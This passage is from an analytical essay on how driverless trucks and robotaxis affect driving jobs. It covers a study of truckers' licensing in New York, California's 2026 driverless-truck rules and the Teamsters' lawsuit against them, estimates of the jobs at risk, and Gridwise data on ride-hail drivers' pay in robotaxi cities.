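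The formula wrongly assumes that a displaced driver will never earn anything again. The driver could take the $45,000 job after losing the trucking job. If switching costs $100,000 either way, a working trucker never gains by leaving early, because that means paying the cost sooner and earning $15,000 a year less in the meantime. A newcomer earns an extra $15,000 for each year in trucking but has a yearly risk δ of having to pay the $100,000 switching cost, so entering trucking loses money on average only if δ is above 15%.

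Real drivers probably fall between these two versions, because retraining gets harder with age and thousands of other displaced truckers might be looking for work at the same time. In both versions, it takes less risk to scare off newcomers than to make working truckers quit, which fits the New York licences and the truck-stop survey.

### Other explanations for the New York figures

Residents of New York zip codes with more ties to robotaxi areas earn more and are more likely to have a degree than residents of neighbouring zip codes. Salman measures truckers as a share of all licences issued. If young graduates moved into these zip codes after the pandemic and got New York licences, the truckers' share would fall even if no one gave up trucking. Salman's adjustments for education and earnings help, but they use averages for 2017 to 2021 and would not account for people who arrived in 2022.

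Salman has a good reply to part of this. Salman matched each zip code that had robotaxis with one that didn't but was similar in population, age, education, race, density and earnings, then repeated the analysis using ties to the zip codes without robotaxis. Those ties had no statistically significant effect on licences, so having friends in prosperous cities is probably not enough to explain the result. But Salman did not match zip codes by the industries people worked in. Friends in San Francisco are unusually likely to work in technology, and they may have said a lot about automation that was unrelated to Waymo's cars.

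Year-by-year results are mixed. Licences generally fell most where friend exposure had just risen, as expected if news of robotaxis was the cause. But in the comparison for 2023, the share of truckers rose in places where exposure had grown in 2017, and by more than the drop that Salman links to new exposure in 2022. Both increases in exposure came from the Phoenix area, so the analysis may have trouble distinguishing them.

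Salman argues that robotaxis would worry truckers because they show how far self-driving technology has come. But Waymo's robotaxis were then carrying passengers mostly on city streets, which should have alarmed bus and delivery drivers at least as much as people who haul freight between cities. Only the Class A drivers seem to have reacted, perhaps because years of predictions had singled out long-haul trucking and made them readier to believe the news. California did not even allow driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds, under what D'Agostino (2026), in *Autonomous Trucking Combined with Appropriate Policy Could Increase Job Quality*, calls a "decade-long ban". In July 2023, a month after Salman's New York records end, Waymo put its trucking programme on hold.

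### The figure of 180,000

In the 2025 draft, Salman applied the 9% fall to the country's roughly two million heavy-truck drivers and calculated 180,000 fewer drivers for each standard deviation of friend exposure. The dissertation omits this number, and readers should probably ignore it.

The main New York estimate comes from about 270 zip codes, which are on average roughly as densely populated as San Francisco, but trucking is also a big employer in very different places. More importantly, the study compares areas with one another. If a well-connected part of Queens lost ten truckers and carriers hired ten more in Ohio, Salman's method would still show an effect, even though the total number of truckers in the country hadn't changed.

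Salman's national estimate is much lower. In the American Community Survey, one standard deviation more friend exposure reduced the share of workers who drive trucks by 1.2%. That would be about 24,000 of the same two million drivers. This may be too low, because the survey data stop in 2021 and include sales and delivery drivers, who have less reason to worry. The estimate also has the same problem with Ohio.

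### How fear could speed up automation

Salman suggests that fear of driverless trucks could help bring about their adoption. If fewer people are willing to drive trucks, carriers have to raise pay to attract them, and each driverless truck then saves more money. For example, a carrier that pays a driver $60,000 a year would keep the driver if leasing a driverless system cost $65,000 a year. If a shortage pushed the driver's pay up to $66,000, the carrier would lease the system instead, and the next 22-year-olds considering the job would have more reason to avoid it.

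Salman does not test this, and the effect is probably weak for now. The 3% rise in earnings would take the driver in this example to $61,800, which matters only if automation is already almost cheap enough to replace drivers. Higher pay also can't make regulators issue permits faster. The shortage has some benefit, because fewer truckers will be in the job when driverless trucks arrive.

The higher pay can mislead people, though. Cavounidis and colleagues found that teamsters' wages, relative to those in similar trades, were about 8% higher in 1919 than before America entered the First World War, and then fell by about 20% within a year. A young man who bought a team of horses in 1919 because of those wages did so at a very bad time. The war may account for some of the rise, although the amount of rail freight was roughly flat.

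### What drivers could claim

Someone who avoided trucking because he feared driverless trucks has little claim to the pay he lost. In the example above, he gives up $15,000 a year, or $150,000 over ten years, but he also avoids the risk of a $100,000 bill. Nobody could tell him apart from all the other people who never became truckers. If he judged the risk sensibly and the trucks came late, he lost the pay through bad luck and not because anyone wronged him.

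A driver who left has a better complaint if someone frightened him without good reason. Developers benefit when investors believe that driverless trucks are close. Securities law gives those investors some protection against false statements, but a trucker who hears the same prediction and sells his truck has no similar protection. A company wrongs him if it publicly promises driverless trucks in three years while privately expecting to need ten. This would be very hard to prove, because many forecasts were sincere. As Salman notes, a 2017 report from the National Academies, which had no commercial stake in driverless trucks, also expected self-driving vehicles to be widespread by now.

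Governments sometimes compensate people for losses caused by the expectation of a change. When a British authority plans a road, homes in its path can become almost impossible to sell years before building starts, and many owner-occupiers can require the authority to buy their home at the price it would have had without the plan. The road plan shows which homes are affected, but a carrier's order for 500 driverless trucks does not show which drivers might lose their jobs.

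Drivers who did leave and paid for their own retraining have a stronger case. Suppose a state sets up a transition fund to compensate or retrain drivers who lose work, but the fund pays only those still driving on the day the trucks arrive. A woman who retrained at her own expense two years earlier gets nothing, although she did what a sensible adviser would have told her. The rule also gives other drivers a reason to keep driving until they qualify for the payment. The fund could instead cover anyone who had driven for several years and left after the state first allowed driverless trucks. Some of the money would go to people who would have left anyway, but that seems tolerable.

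An early promise of help could also prevent some of the loss. In the version of the example where displaced drivers find other work, newcomers stay away because of the possible $100,000 bill. If a fund credibly promised to pay half of it, they would accept a risk of 30% a year instead of 15%, and more of them would take the better-paid job while it lasted.

Shoag and colleagues favour better information, which is cheaper. Half the drivers in their survey thought a single community college course would cost more than $600, but the average cost after financial aid is close to zero. The worried drivers who knew the most about these costs were no keener than others to invest further in trucking. But the researchers also calculated that knowing the true cost might not be enough to make drivers leave. Even if half of all trucking jobs were going to disappear, a driver who cared only about expected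 income would do better to gamble on keeping one than to retrain as long as trucking wages kept growing, so accurate advice for many drivers might be to stay.

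## California's driverless-truck rules and the jobs at risk

How long a trucker can sensibly stay in the job depends partly on when governments allow driverless trucks. California was the only state with a rule explicitly banning them until its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lifted the ban on 28 April 2026. Companies can now apply to run driverless vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). On 5 August Teamsters California, which represents about 250,000 workers in trucking and other industries, asked an Alameda County court to overturn the rules. Days later the DMV issued the first test permits, to Aurora and Kodiak.

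### What the rules allow

A company has to go through three stages. It first tests its trucks with a safety operator behind the wheel who takes over when something goes wrong, then tests them with nobody in the driver's seat, and then can apply for a deployment permit. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025), companies could charge for freight they carry during tests, so a driverless truck could take paid work from a driver as early as the second stage.

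Each testing stage requires 500,000 miles, but the DMV proposed to accept up to 400,000 of them from other states, which leaves at least 100,000 to be driven in California. Five trucks that each cover 100,000 miles a year could drive that minimum in about ten weeks. Persuading the DMV that the trucks are safe will probably take longer. Popa reports that Kodiak had only a handful of trucks on California roads in August, mostly around its office in Mountain View.

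The rules leave some freight to human drivers: household moves, oversize loads, bulk liquids in tankers and hazardous materials that require a warning placard. Driverless trucks must also keep off local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, unless the road is on a direct route between warehouses, freight hubs or other non-residential sites. A truck could therefore drive itself from a port to a distribution centre, but deliveries on residential streets with those limits would still need a human driver.

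### The missing economic study

Before a California agency adopts a rule with an economic impact above $50 million in a year, it must complete a Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment. This detailed study must estimate how many jobs the rule would create and eliminate, and the state's Department of Finance reviews it. The DMV did only a short assessment because it expected the rules to cost companies $5.8 million in the first year, which manufacturers would spend on reporting data. It also judged the rules "unlikely to eliminate jobs in California".

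The union's estimate is about fifty times higher. Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that the union puts direct costs at almost $288 million in the first year, and the total at almost $576 million with indirect costs. The union points to what companies would spend on buildings, trucks, test drivers and technicians as they move into California. Drivers' lost wages do not seem to be the main part of the estimate. The union is therefore using the industry's promised investment to argue for a study of possible job losses.

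The $50 million threshold covers benefits as well as costs, as Teamsters California (2026) points out. The California DMV could answer that the rules don't oblige anyone to open a depot in the state, so investment in depots is not an effect of the rules. But in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the department predicted a "positive economic impact" as more manufacturers entered the state. If it counts their arrival as a benefit to business, it should presumably also count it when adding up the rules' effects.

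The union's case is weaker when it mocks the DMV for predicting no job losses. Most trucks will probably still have safety operators in the first year, so the rules might put more people in cabs than they remove. But the DMV's prediction may not hold for many years after that. A test based on first-year dollars is badly suited to a technology that could take a decade or two to change an occupation.

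The DMV also had little basis for any prediction about jobs. The eight documents it listed as those it relied on deal with matters such as crash risk, remote assistance and hard braking, and none is about employment. Governor Gavin Newsom had evidently expected some effect on jobs, because in 2023 he asked the state's labour agency to lead discussions on how to limit it. He made the request while vetoing a bill that would have required a human driver in every self-driving truck. The Teamsters backed that bill, according to LAist. Newsom vetoed a similar one in 2024.

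Both the DMV and the Department of Finance declined to comment on the lawsuit when Riquelmy asked, so the state's position has to be taken from its published documents. The DMV describes, with some justification, "an extensive public comment and review process". It held workshops in 2023 and circulated a draft in 2024. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records three rounds of written comments, with 80 in the first, and a hearing at which 30 people spoke. A firm representing the Teamsters submitted written comments. The union's complaint that the DMV kept the public "in the dark" is therefore exaggerated if it means that nobody could comment.

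The better complaint is that drivers had nothing specific to comment on. A trucker could tell the hearing that she feared for her job, but the DMV had published no estimate of job losses for her to challenge. Manufacturers could object to particular provisions, and they won several changes. The DMV dropped a plan to make companies list every route their heavy trucks would use after manufacturers called it burdensome. It also replaced a ten-day deadline for companies to answer its questions about incidents with a duty to make a "good faith effort" within a reasonable time. These changes may be sensible, but they show how much easier it is to influence a decision when the agency has published something specific.

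The case therefore concerns procedural justice. The union can win by showing that the DMV decided without information that the law entitles the public to see. It does not have to prove that driverless trucks are dangerous, or even that they will eliminate jobs. The study might well have favoured the rules, but drivers would have had a chance to dispute it before the DMV decided.

The legal argument is serious. In 2013 California's Supreme Court struck down a tax rule for oil refineries because the agency had not properly assessed its economic effects. However, the law defines a major rule by its impact "as estimated by the agency", which gives the DMV some basis for defending its own figure.

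No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The state could reverse the rules before one comes, since Xavier Becerra promised to do so while running for governor and Newsom's successor takes office in January. Reversing them would be another rule change, so if its impact exceeded $50 million, the state would have to study the economic effects of banning driverless trucks.

### Are 200,000 jobs at risk?

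In its complaint, the Teamsters union argues that driverless trucks could "eventually wipe out" the jobs of more than 200,000 employed semi-truck drivers in California and could affect a similar number of self-employed drivers (quoted in Carscoops, *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs*). News coverage then reported the total of about 400,000, including Bonk (2026), *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*.

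The United States has a little over two million heavy-truck drivers, and California has somewhat more than a tenth of the country's population. The figure of 200,000 is therefore roughly the number of employed heavy-truck drivers in the state. It is an upper limit on the jobs that driverless trucks could replace, and the union does not say when this might happen.

The self-employed half of the total is harder to defend. The union counts drivers of vehicles between 10,001 and 25,999 pounds, which are mostly box trucks and other medium-sized delivery vehicles. Much of their work is local, and some of it is on slow residential streets where the rules bar driverless trucks. In January 2023 a Teamsters official said California had 500,000 commercial truck drivers (Fortune, 2023), so the union's total of 400,000 would be most of them.

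Estimates of the jobs at risk vary widely, largely because researchers counted different things. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, published the most alarming scenario in *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport* (2017), which it prepared with truck makers, hauliers and transport unions. In that scenario, driverless trucks spread very quickly, and up to 4.4 million of a projected 6.4 million truckers in the United States and Europe could be redundant by 2030. This now looks close to impossible, because carriers would have to replace more than a million drivers a year from now on, while the company that builds Aurora's trucks was hoping to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year.

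Groshen, Helper and colleagues (2018), in *Preparing U.S. Workers and Employers for an Autonomous Vehicle Future*, simulated the adoption of self-driving cars and trucks at several speeds. They estimated that automation would eliminate 1.3 to 2.3 million American jobs over 30 years, with few losses before 2030 and a peak of about 100,000 a year in the 2040s. This timing looks reasonable so far. They used evidence from earlier layoffs to calculate that each displaced worker would lose about $80,000 in lifetime income. Their total of $180 billion is for the upper end of the range of job losses, and the lower end would come to about $104 billion. Neither total includes jobs lost when laid-off workers spend less in local shops.

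Other researchers counted only long-distance trucking, because freeway driving is easier to automate than city driving. *Driverless? Autonomous Trucks and the Future of the American Trucker*, by Steve Viscelli, a sociologist and former long-haul truck driver, projected 294,000 lost jobs, a figure the trucking press covered in 2018. About 83,000 of these were among the best jobs in trucking, with parcel companies and carriers that combine several customers' goods in one trailer. Viscelli expected cheaper freight and online shopping to create new local driving jobs, but feared that most would pay badly.

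Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco reached a similar estimate of 300,000 to 400,000 jobs at risk in *Truck-Driving Jobs: Are They Headed for Rapid Elimination?* (2020). They reduced the two or three million reported in the press because some of the people counted were not really truckers, many others drove locally, and truckers of all kinds do work besides driving that a self-driving system can't take over. The two estimates only partly support each other, since both assume that automation will not extend to city driving. Neither depends on when automation arrives, so its slow start since 2018 doesn't refute them.

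Aniruddh Mohan and Parth Vaishnav counted hours instead of jobs in *Impact of automation on long haul trucking operator-hours in the United States* (2022). They found that automation could affect up to 94% of long-haul hours if driverless trucks could work in all weather, but about 10% if the trucks ran only in the southern states where companies were then testing them. The lower figure is probably the better guide for the next few years. California's decision should raise it somewhat, because trucks that already cross Texas and Arizona could continue to Los Angeles and its port.

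If California has a tenth of the long-haul jobs that Gittleman and Monaco counted, automation threatens roughly 30,000 to 40,000 jobs there. That is less than a fifth of the union's figure for employed drivers. The number could be higher, since many California truckers shuttle containers between ports and warehouses. A long-haul estimate leaves out those short trips, but the state now allows driverless trucks on that kind of route.

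### A 600-mile haul between two hubs

Viscelli had in mind what the industry calls the transfer-hub model, as did Mohan and Vaishnav. A local driver takes a trailer from a warehouse to a hub beside the freeway. A driverless truck hauls it to another hub near its destination, where a second local driver collects it and makes the delivery.

Suppose a load has to go 600 miles, and each hub is 25 miles from the warehouse it serves. The 50 local miles take two hours at an average of 25 mph, and the 550 miles between the hubs take ten hours at 55 mph. Loading, waiting and paperwork at the two warehouses take another two hours. A trucker who does the whole job works 14 hours, 12 of them driving, and must take ten hours off along the way because federal rules allow only 11 hours of driving before a break of that length.

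With hubs, people still do the two hours of local driving and the two hours at the warehouses. They also spend perhaps half an hour at each hub swapping tractors and inspecting the trailer. That makes five hours of human work, or 36% of the original 14. If the local drivers have no load to bring back, their return trips add two hours, which brings the total to seven, half of the original.

Using transfer hubs makes little sense on a 150-mile haul. The driverless part would be 100 miles and take less than two hours. One trucker could do the entire job in just under six hours, while using hubs would require five hours of human work, or seven if the local drivers return empty. This is why forecasts based on transfer hubs leave out most local drivers.

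The five hours that remain go to drivers who live near the hubs, who may not include the person who used to work the 14. Some long-haul truckers would be glad to take this work and sleep at home, even for less money, but one who lives 200 miles from the nearest hub would have to move.

California's rules don't guarantee even these five hours. They allow a driverless truck to use slow local roads on a direct route between warehouses, so if both warehouses are near a freeway, the truck might eventually make the whole trip without a driver. That would leave only the two hours of warehouse work, which warehouse staff could do.

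### Retirements and the speed of adoption

In the 600-mile example, automation removes nine of every 14 hours, or 64%. If the same were true of all 30,000 long-haul jobs in the low estimate for California, the work of about 19,300 drivers would disappear. Carriers would not necessarily dismiss that many people, because some drivers would have retired anyway.

Groshen and colleagues estimate that displaced drivers would have an average of 16 working years left. If drivers' remaining careers are spread evenly between zero and 32 years, about one in 32 retires each year, or roughly 940 of 30,000 drivers. Carriers could stop hiring and let retirements shrink the workforce, dismissing drivers only when retirements are not enough.

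| Time taken to remove the work of 19,300 drivers | Retirements | Dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4,700 | 14,600 |
| 10 years | 9,400 | 9,900 |
| 20 years | 18,800 | 500 |

The same number of jobs disappears in each case, but when the losses are spread over 20 years, almost nobody is dismissed. How fast the jobs disappear matters to current drivers about as much as how many disappear. Young people who would have become truckers still lose an option, but each loses far less than a 50-year-old with a truck loan.

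The sums understate the harm to drivers. Retirements may come in one city while the driverless trucks arrive in another, and a carrier that automates its busiest route won't necessarily wait for its drivers to reach 65. Many long-haul truckers are also paid by the mile, so a carrier could reduce all its drivers' incomes by giving them fewer miles, without dismissing anyone.

For now, though, driverless trucks are arriving more slowly than drivers are retiring. A driverless truck needs no sleep, so it might do the long-haul work of two or three people. A thousand new trucks a year would then replace at most 3,000 drivers. If the country has 300,000 long-haul drivers and one in 32 retires each year, more than 9,000 leave. On paper, production would have to more than triple before carriers needed to dismiss anyone. At 10,000 trucks a year, retirements would cover less than a third of the jobs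 lost.

In the International Transport Forum's fast-adoption scenarios, more than two million current drivers in the United States and Europe could be displaced, even if the prospect of automation discouraged newcomers from entering trucking. Salman later found that it may have done so in New York. The Forum suggested that governments consider a temporary permit system to control how quickly driverless trucks enter service. California uses its permits to check safety, and its rules do not link the number of driverless trucks to the number of drivers about to retire.

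More than 5,000 people die each year in American crashes involving large trucks. If driverless trucks turn out to be safer, some people would die because a state slowed their adoption. That safety benefit is plausible but unproven, and the evidence for trucks is much thinner than the evidence for robotaxis. Human-driven trucks are involved in roughly one or two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so the 440,000 miles that Aurora's trucks had covered by June 2026 are too few to show whether they are safer.

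### The case against the lawsuit

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, agrees with the union on a central point. In its *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026), Mark Dalton writes that the DMV "made a mistake and needs to deliver its study". But he opposes repealing the rules, arguing that this would bring back a total ban because of a paperwork error while the industry expands in the more than 30 other states that allow the technology.

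That is a reasonable complaint, but Dalton overstates it by claiming that the union isn't asking for the study. According to Riquelmy, the union wants the judge to declare the rules major, which would require the state to complete one. Dalton also accuses the union of hiding an argument about jobs behind talk of safety. The union does put safety first, but it argues openly about jobs in the same press release, calling self-driving trucks "an existential threat to the livelihoods" of its members.

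Dalton's most interesting argument is that when motor trucks replaced horses, the early Teamsters retrained their members to drive them instead of fighting the change. This is good evidence that a union can adapt to a new technology, but motor trucks still needed drivers. Members replaced by driverless trucks would have to retrain for other work, and the jobs in maintenance and remote assistance may be too few or too far away.

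Dalton is also only partly right that the industry would go elsewhere. Engineering and testing jobs can move to Texas, and some did during the ban. But a container that arrives in Long Beach still has to cross California, and if the state bans driverless trucks, a person has to drive it to the border. A ban would therefore protect some driving jobs while it lasted, and Californians would probably pay more for freight as a result.

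Companies that make or buy the technology emphasise efficiency and labour shortages. Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, called the rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). William Hall, who owns a container-hauling company at the Port of Oakland, told ABC7 News that the biggest problem for any trucking company is finding and keeping drivers (*California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback*). The American Trucking Associations, which represents carriers, put the national shortage at about 80,000 drivers in 2021.

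If there really are 80,000 jobs that nobody will take, driverless trucks could do that work without displacing anyone. But economists are sceptical of a shortage that lasts for decades, since employers can usually fill jobs by paying more. Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco, in *Is the U.S. labor market for truck drivers broken?* (2019), found that this labour market works about as well as those for other blue-collar jobs. Large long-haul carriers lose drivers at a very high rate, but many of those drivers go to another trucking company. They may leave because of what the carriers pay and how long they keep people away from home.

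The shortage argument also fits awkwardly with the business case for driverless trucks. Filling vacancies would be a small market compared with replacing drivers in general, and investors are presumably hoping for more. The union makes a similar point in its complaint, noting that one of the companies' stated aims is to reduce the need for commercial drivers.

According to ABC7 News, the union called the DMV's decision to allow driverless heavy trucks "reckless" and promised to "use every tool necessary" to stop it. The union wants a law requiring a human safety operator in every self-driving truck, and cites a poll in which four in five California voters supported one. Such a law would preserve a job in each cab, but it would also remove most of the savings that make the trucks worth buying, so in practice it would be close to a ban.

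California could adopt a less drastic remedy than either side proposes. The first permits require a safety operator, so those tests can continue without putting any trucker out of work. The state could complete the study, publish its estimate of job losses and let drivers respond before it allows a company to remove the operator.

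## Ride-hail drivers' pay in five robotaxi cities

Driverless trucks are still too rare to measure their effect on truckers' pay, but robotaxis are common enough in some cities that their effect on Uber and Lyft drivers should be visible by now. Most of the American figures come from Gridwise, whose app tracks drivers' earnings and mileage. Since 2025 it has published three comparisons of robotaxi cities with the whole country. In the first two, drivers in most of the robotaxi cities earned less per hour than a year earlier. In the third, San Francisco drivers earned 16% more per quarter than two years earlier. These results can all be true, but none shows how much of the change robotaxis caused.

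### How a robotaxi changes a driver's pay

A driver's hourly pay is the number of trips per hour multiplied by the average pay per trip, and robotaxis can change both. A driver who completes two trips an hour at $12 each earns $24 an hour.

Most obviously, robotaxis take trips a human would have driven, so drivers wait longer between fares. Which trips they take also matters. UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber's Conundrum* describes a simulation by Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin, based on 1.1 million trips in New York, in which a ride-hail company runs its own robotaxis alongside human drivers. The company sends the robotaxis to the best fares, and drivers start quitting faster than it can replace them. When too many riders can't get a car, it gives fares back to the human drivers, but only until it has enough robotaxis to do without them. The closest real cases are Atlanta and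 Austin, where riders order a Waymo through Uber's app. In San Francisco and Los Angeles, riders use Waymo's own app, so Uber doesn't decide which fares Waymo gets.

Robotaxis could also push down fares. Gridwise cites an S&P Global projection that robotaxis will probably have to charge about $1 a mile to make money at scale, while rides with human drivers cost about $3.25 a mile. A five-mile trip would then cost about $5 instead of $16, and hardly any drivers could make a living at that fare. For now, Waymo still charges more than Uber and Lyft in the Bay Area, where The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* puts the average fare at $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft.

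Uber and Lyft can protect drivers from lower fares, at least for a while, by keeping less of each fare or paying bonuses. Tunay Tunca, who models competition between these companies and robotaxis, explains in Maryland Smith's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) that they use these methods to get more drivers onto the road. In Tunca's model, price competition also attracts so many new riders that people wait longer for a car. Drivers would then find passengers easily, so competition from a robotaxi company could in principle make them busier than before.

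### Lower hourly pay in 2025

Gridwise used different dates and measures each time, so the columns below are not a single trend.

| | Hourly pay, July 2024 to July 2025 | Hourly pay, late 2024 to late 2025 | Platform fee rate, spring 2024 to spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | not covered | no fall | −28.7% |
| Austin | −5.3% | no fall | −18.4% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −3.7% | −3.3% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | −0.4% | −12.9% |
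| San Francisco | −6.9% | −1.7% | −46.3% |
| Nationwide | +1.0% | +1.8% | +6.9% |

The details that The Rideshare Guy gives for that year cast some doubt on the first column's suggestion that robotaxis were hurting drivers in every city Gridwise examined. In Austin and Phoenix, drivers spent slightly more of their time carrying passengers than a year before, so their hourly pay fell because the companies paid them less for the time they were busy, not because they waited longer. Incentive pay per trip fell by about a third in Austin and by more than 64% in Phoenix, but it also fell by 47% nationwide, mostly in places without robotaxis.

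Some experienced Austin drivers told The Rideshare Guy that their earnings had dropped by 30 to 40% since Waymo arrived. Waymo had only about 100 cars in the city at the time. At its recent national average of 125 rides per car a week, they would have provided 12,500 rides a week, about as many as 160 full-time drivers completing two trips an hour. Waymo could have caused such a drop for drivers who worked mainly in the few neighbourhoods it served, but 100 cars could hardly have done so across the city.

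In the second comparison, Gridwise (2026) added Atlanta and measured trips per hour. These fell by 5.3% in the five cities in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, about twice the national fall of 2.6%. A driver who completes 5.3% fewer trips per hour needs about 5.6% more per trip to earn the same hourly pay (1/0.947 ≈ 1.056). The driver who made $24 an hour from two $12 trips would now complete 1.894 trips an hour and need about $12.67 for each.

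Los Angeles had the largest fall in trips per hour, at nearly 10%. Pay per trip would have had to rise by 11% to offset it. The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare* reports that hourly pay there fell by only 3.7%, so pay per trip must have risen by about 7%. In Austin, hourly base pay fell but total hourly pay didn't, presumably because bonuses and incentives made up the difference.

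Longer waits seem to explain less than half of the 5.3% fall in trips per hour. According to Quartz, the share of online time that drivers spent carrying passengers fell by 2.5% in the robotaxi cities and 2.1% nationwide. If that share fell by 2.5% while trips per hour fell by 5.3%, the average trip in the robotaxi cities must have taken about 3% longer. The same calculation for the whole country gives an increase of only half a percent. Waymo may be taking short city trips and leaving drivers the longer ones, or traffic may have become worse. In either case, part of the extra pay per trip is for more time driving.

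### Lower platform fees in 2026

The third comparison is mostly about the platform fee, the part of the rider's payment that Uber or Lyft keeps. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* reports that between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026, the median fee rate fell by 17.6% in the five robotaxi cities and rose by 6.9% elsewhere. Bonuses in the robotaxi cities rose from $0.50 to $1.43 per trip, while incentives, which Gridwise counts separately, fell from $0.41 to $0.18, for a combined increase of 70 cents per trip.

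San Francisco changed most. The median price riders paid stayed at $16.95, but the company's median fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64. Drivers had been getting at most $13.85 per trip after the old fee, so if they received the whole $1.46 difference, their pay per trip rose by at least 10%. This estimate is rough because the median fee and the median price may come from different trips, but the increase could account for most of the 16% rise in quarterly earnings.

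Drivers in San Francisco plausibly gained because of Waymo. Nationwide, Uber's median price rose by 10.3% in the last of those two years alone, so competition may have kept prices down in San Francisco while Uber and Lyft gave up part of their fee to keep drivers. But the companies can't do this for long, because another fee cut of the same size would leave them 18 cents a trip. If Waymo's prices then fell towards $1 a mile, most of the loss would have to come out of drivers' pay. Castro and colleagues' simulation is another reason for caution, because the company in it looks after its drivers only while it needs them.

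The 16% figure is also for earnings per quarter, not per hour. If hourly pay in San Francisco were 5% lower than in 2024, a driver could still earn 16% more per quarter by working 22% longer. The average can also rise when nobody earns more. Suppose one driver works ten hours a week and another works 40, both at $25 an hour. Their average is $625 a week. If the part-timer quits, the average rises to $1,000, although the remaining driver's pay hasn't changed. So it is quite possible that hourly pay fell in 2025 and that the drivers still working in 2026 were earning more per quarter.

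In Los Angeles, by contrast, drivers have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to a Gridwise analysis reported by Tidmarsh (2026) in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*. The fee rate there barely changed, so drivers got little help from the companies.

### Who is in the data and what else changed

Gridwise writes that it "can't separate the effect of AV service from other market factors". One reason is that it compares whole cities with the whole country, and San Francisco differs from the country in many ways besides robotaxis. Another problem is that the comparison starts in spring 2024, when Waymo had no public service in Atlanta or Austin but had run one in Phoenix for years. For Phoenix, the comparison therefore shows what happened as the service grew, but not any effect its arrival had on drivers.

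The data cover more than 800 million trips and $8.5 billion in earnings, but even a sample this large can be unrepresentative. People who install an app to track their earnings probably drive more hours than most drivers and watch bonuses more closely. Gridwise says its estimates of Uber's quarterly results have been closer than Wall Street's, which suggests that the data track the national business well, but this is weaker evidence that they are accurate for any one city. People who stop driving also drop out of the data. If robotaxis push some drivers out of the job, those who remain share the remaining fares, so the data can show pay recovering while leaving out the people who lost the most.

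Several other things also affected pay. From January 2026, a California law let ride-hail companies reduce their insurance against uninsured motorists from $1 million per crash to $60,000 per injured person. Gridwise's *Premium rides are boosting Uber and Lyft* gives cheaper insurance as a likely reason why platform fees rose nationwide, so it evidently doesn't count insurance as part of the fee. Cheaper insurance therefore left more of each fare for the company and the driver to share, which may explain some of San Francisco's rise in pay. TTNews (2026) reports that the World Cup, which began in June 2026, caused large spikes in demand for Uber, and the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Atlanta all hosted matches. But the insurance law and the World Cup affected both Californian cities, and Waymo has large fleets in both, so neither these events nor Waymo's presence alone easily explains why fee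 rates fell by 46% in San Francisco and 3% in Los Angeles.

The companies' own policies can affect pay more than anything Gridwise measured. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) reports that when Lyft guaranteed drivers a minimum share of what riders pay, hourly earnings rose by 18.1% to 80.6%, depending on the group of drivers.

Hourly pay nationwide rose by 7.3% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, to $24.41, partly because riders were booking more expensive types of ride. San Francisco's 16% rise over two years looks less impressive by comparison. Uber was also short of drivers by November, according to PYMNTS's *Uber Battles Driver Shortage as Gross Bookings Jump 20%* (2026), which is a reason to pay bonuses in any city. But bonuses per trip rose by 186% in the robotaxi cities and 41% nationwide, so a general shortage can't fully explain the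 increase. The shortage might be worse in the robotaxi cities if people there are reluctant to take a job they expect to disappear, as Salman thinks happened with trucking.

### Would extra riders make up the difference?

The best evidence that robotaxis could bring drivers more work comes from China. *Beyond Automation* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses records from a large ride-hail app that added robotaxis in one district of a major city in May 2022. Riders could request a robotaxi, a human driver or both. When they requested both, the app's matching system chose which to send, more or less at random from the rider's point of view. The study compared 5,813 people who got at least one robotaxi ride with 9,407 who had asked for one but only got human drivers. It followed both groups for four months before the launch and four months after.

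People who had ridden in a robotaxi took 23.2% more rides in total than the comparison group, and 10.2% more rides for which they had requested only a human driver. Perhaps a pleasant robotaxi ride got them into the habit of using the app.

These percentages represent small increases, because the average person in the comparison group took only 0.75 rides a week. The 23.2% increase is one extra ride every six weeks, and the increase in human-only requests is one extra request every 14 weeks. Some of the extra rides replaced rides on rival apps. Riders who used several apps used this one more where it had robotaxis and less elsewhere. When Shen and colleagues compared robotaxi riders with people who had never requested a robotaxi, the overall increase in human-only trips was too small to distinguish from zero, but the increase was larger when they used riders in another city as the comparison.

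The increase would probably not protect drivers once robotaxis were common. Robotaxis were scarce in the study, and many people who wanted one got a human driver instead. With plenty of robotaxis, most of those requests would go to robotaxis. If robotaxis provide a share s of all rides, the total number of rides has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s) for human drivers to keep as many trips as before. At a share of 10%, which S&P Global projects for the whole country by 2030, the market has to grow by 11%. If every rider in a city took 23.2% more rides, which is far more than the study shows, human drivers would have at least as many trips as before until robotaxis reached a share of about 19%. At 50%, which S&P Global expects around 2041, the market would have to double.

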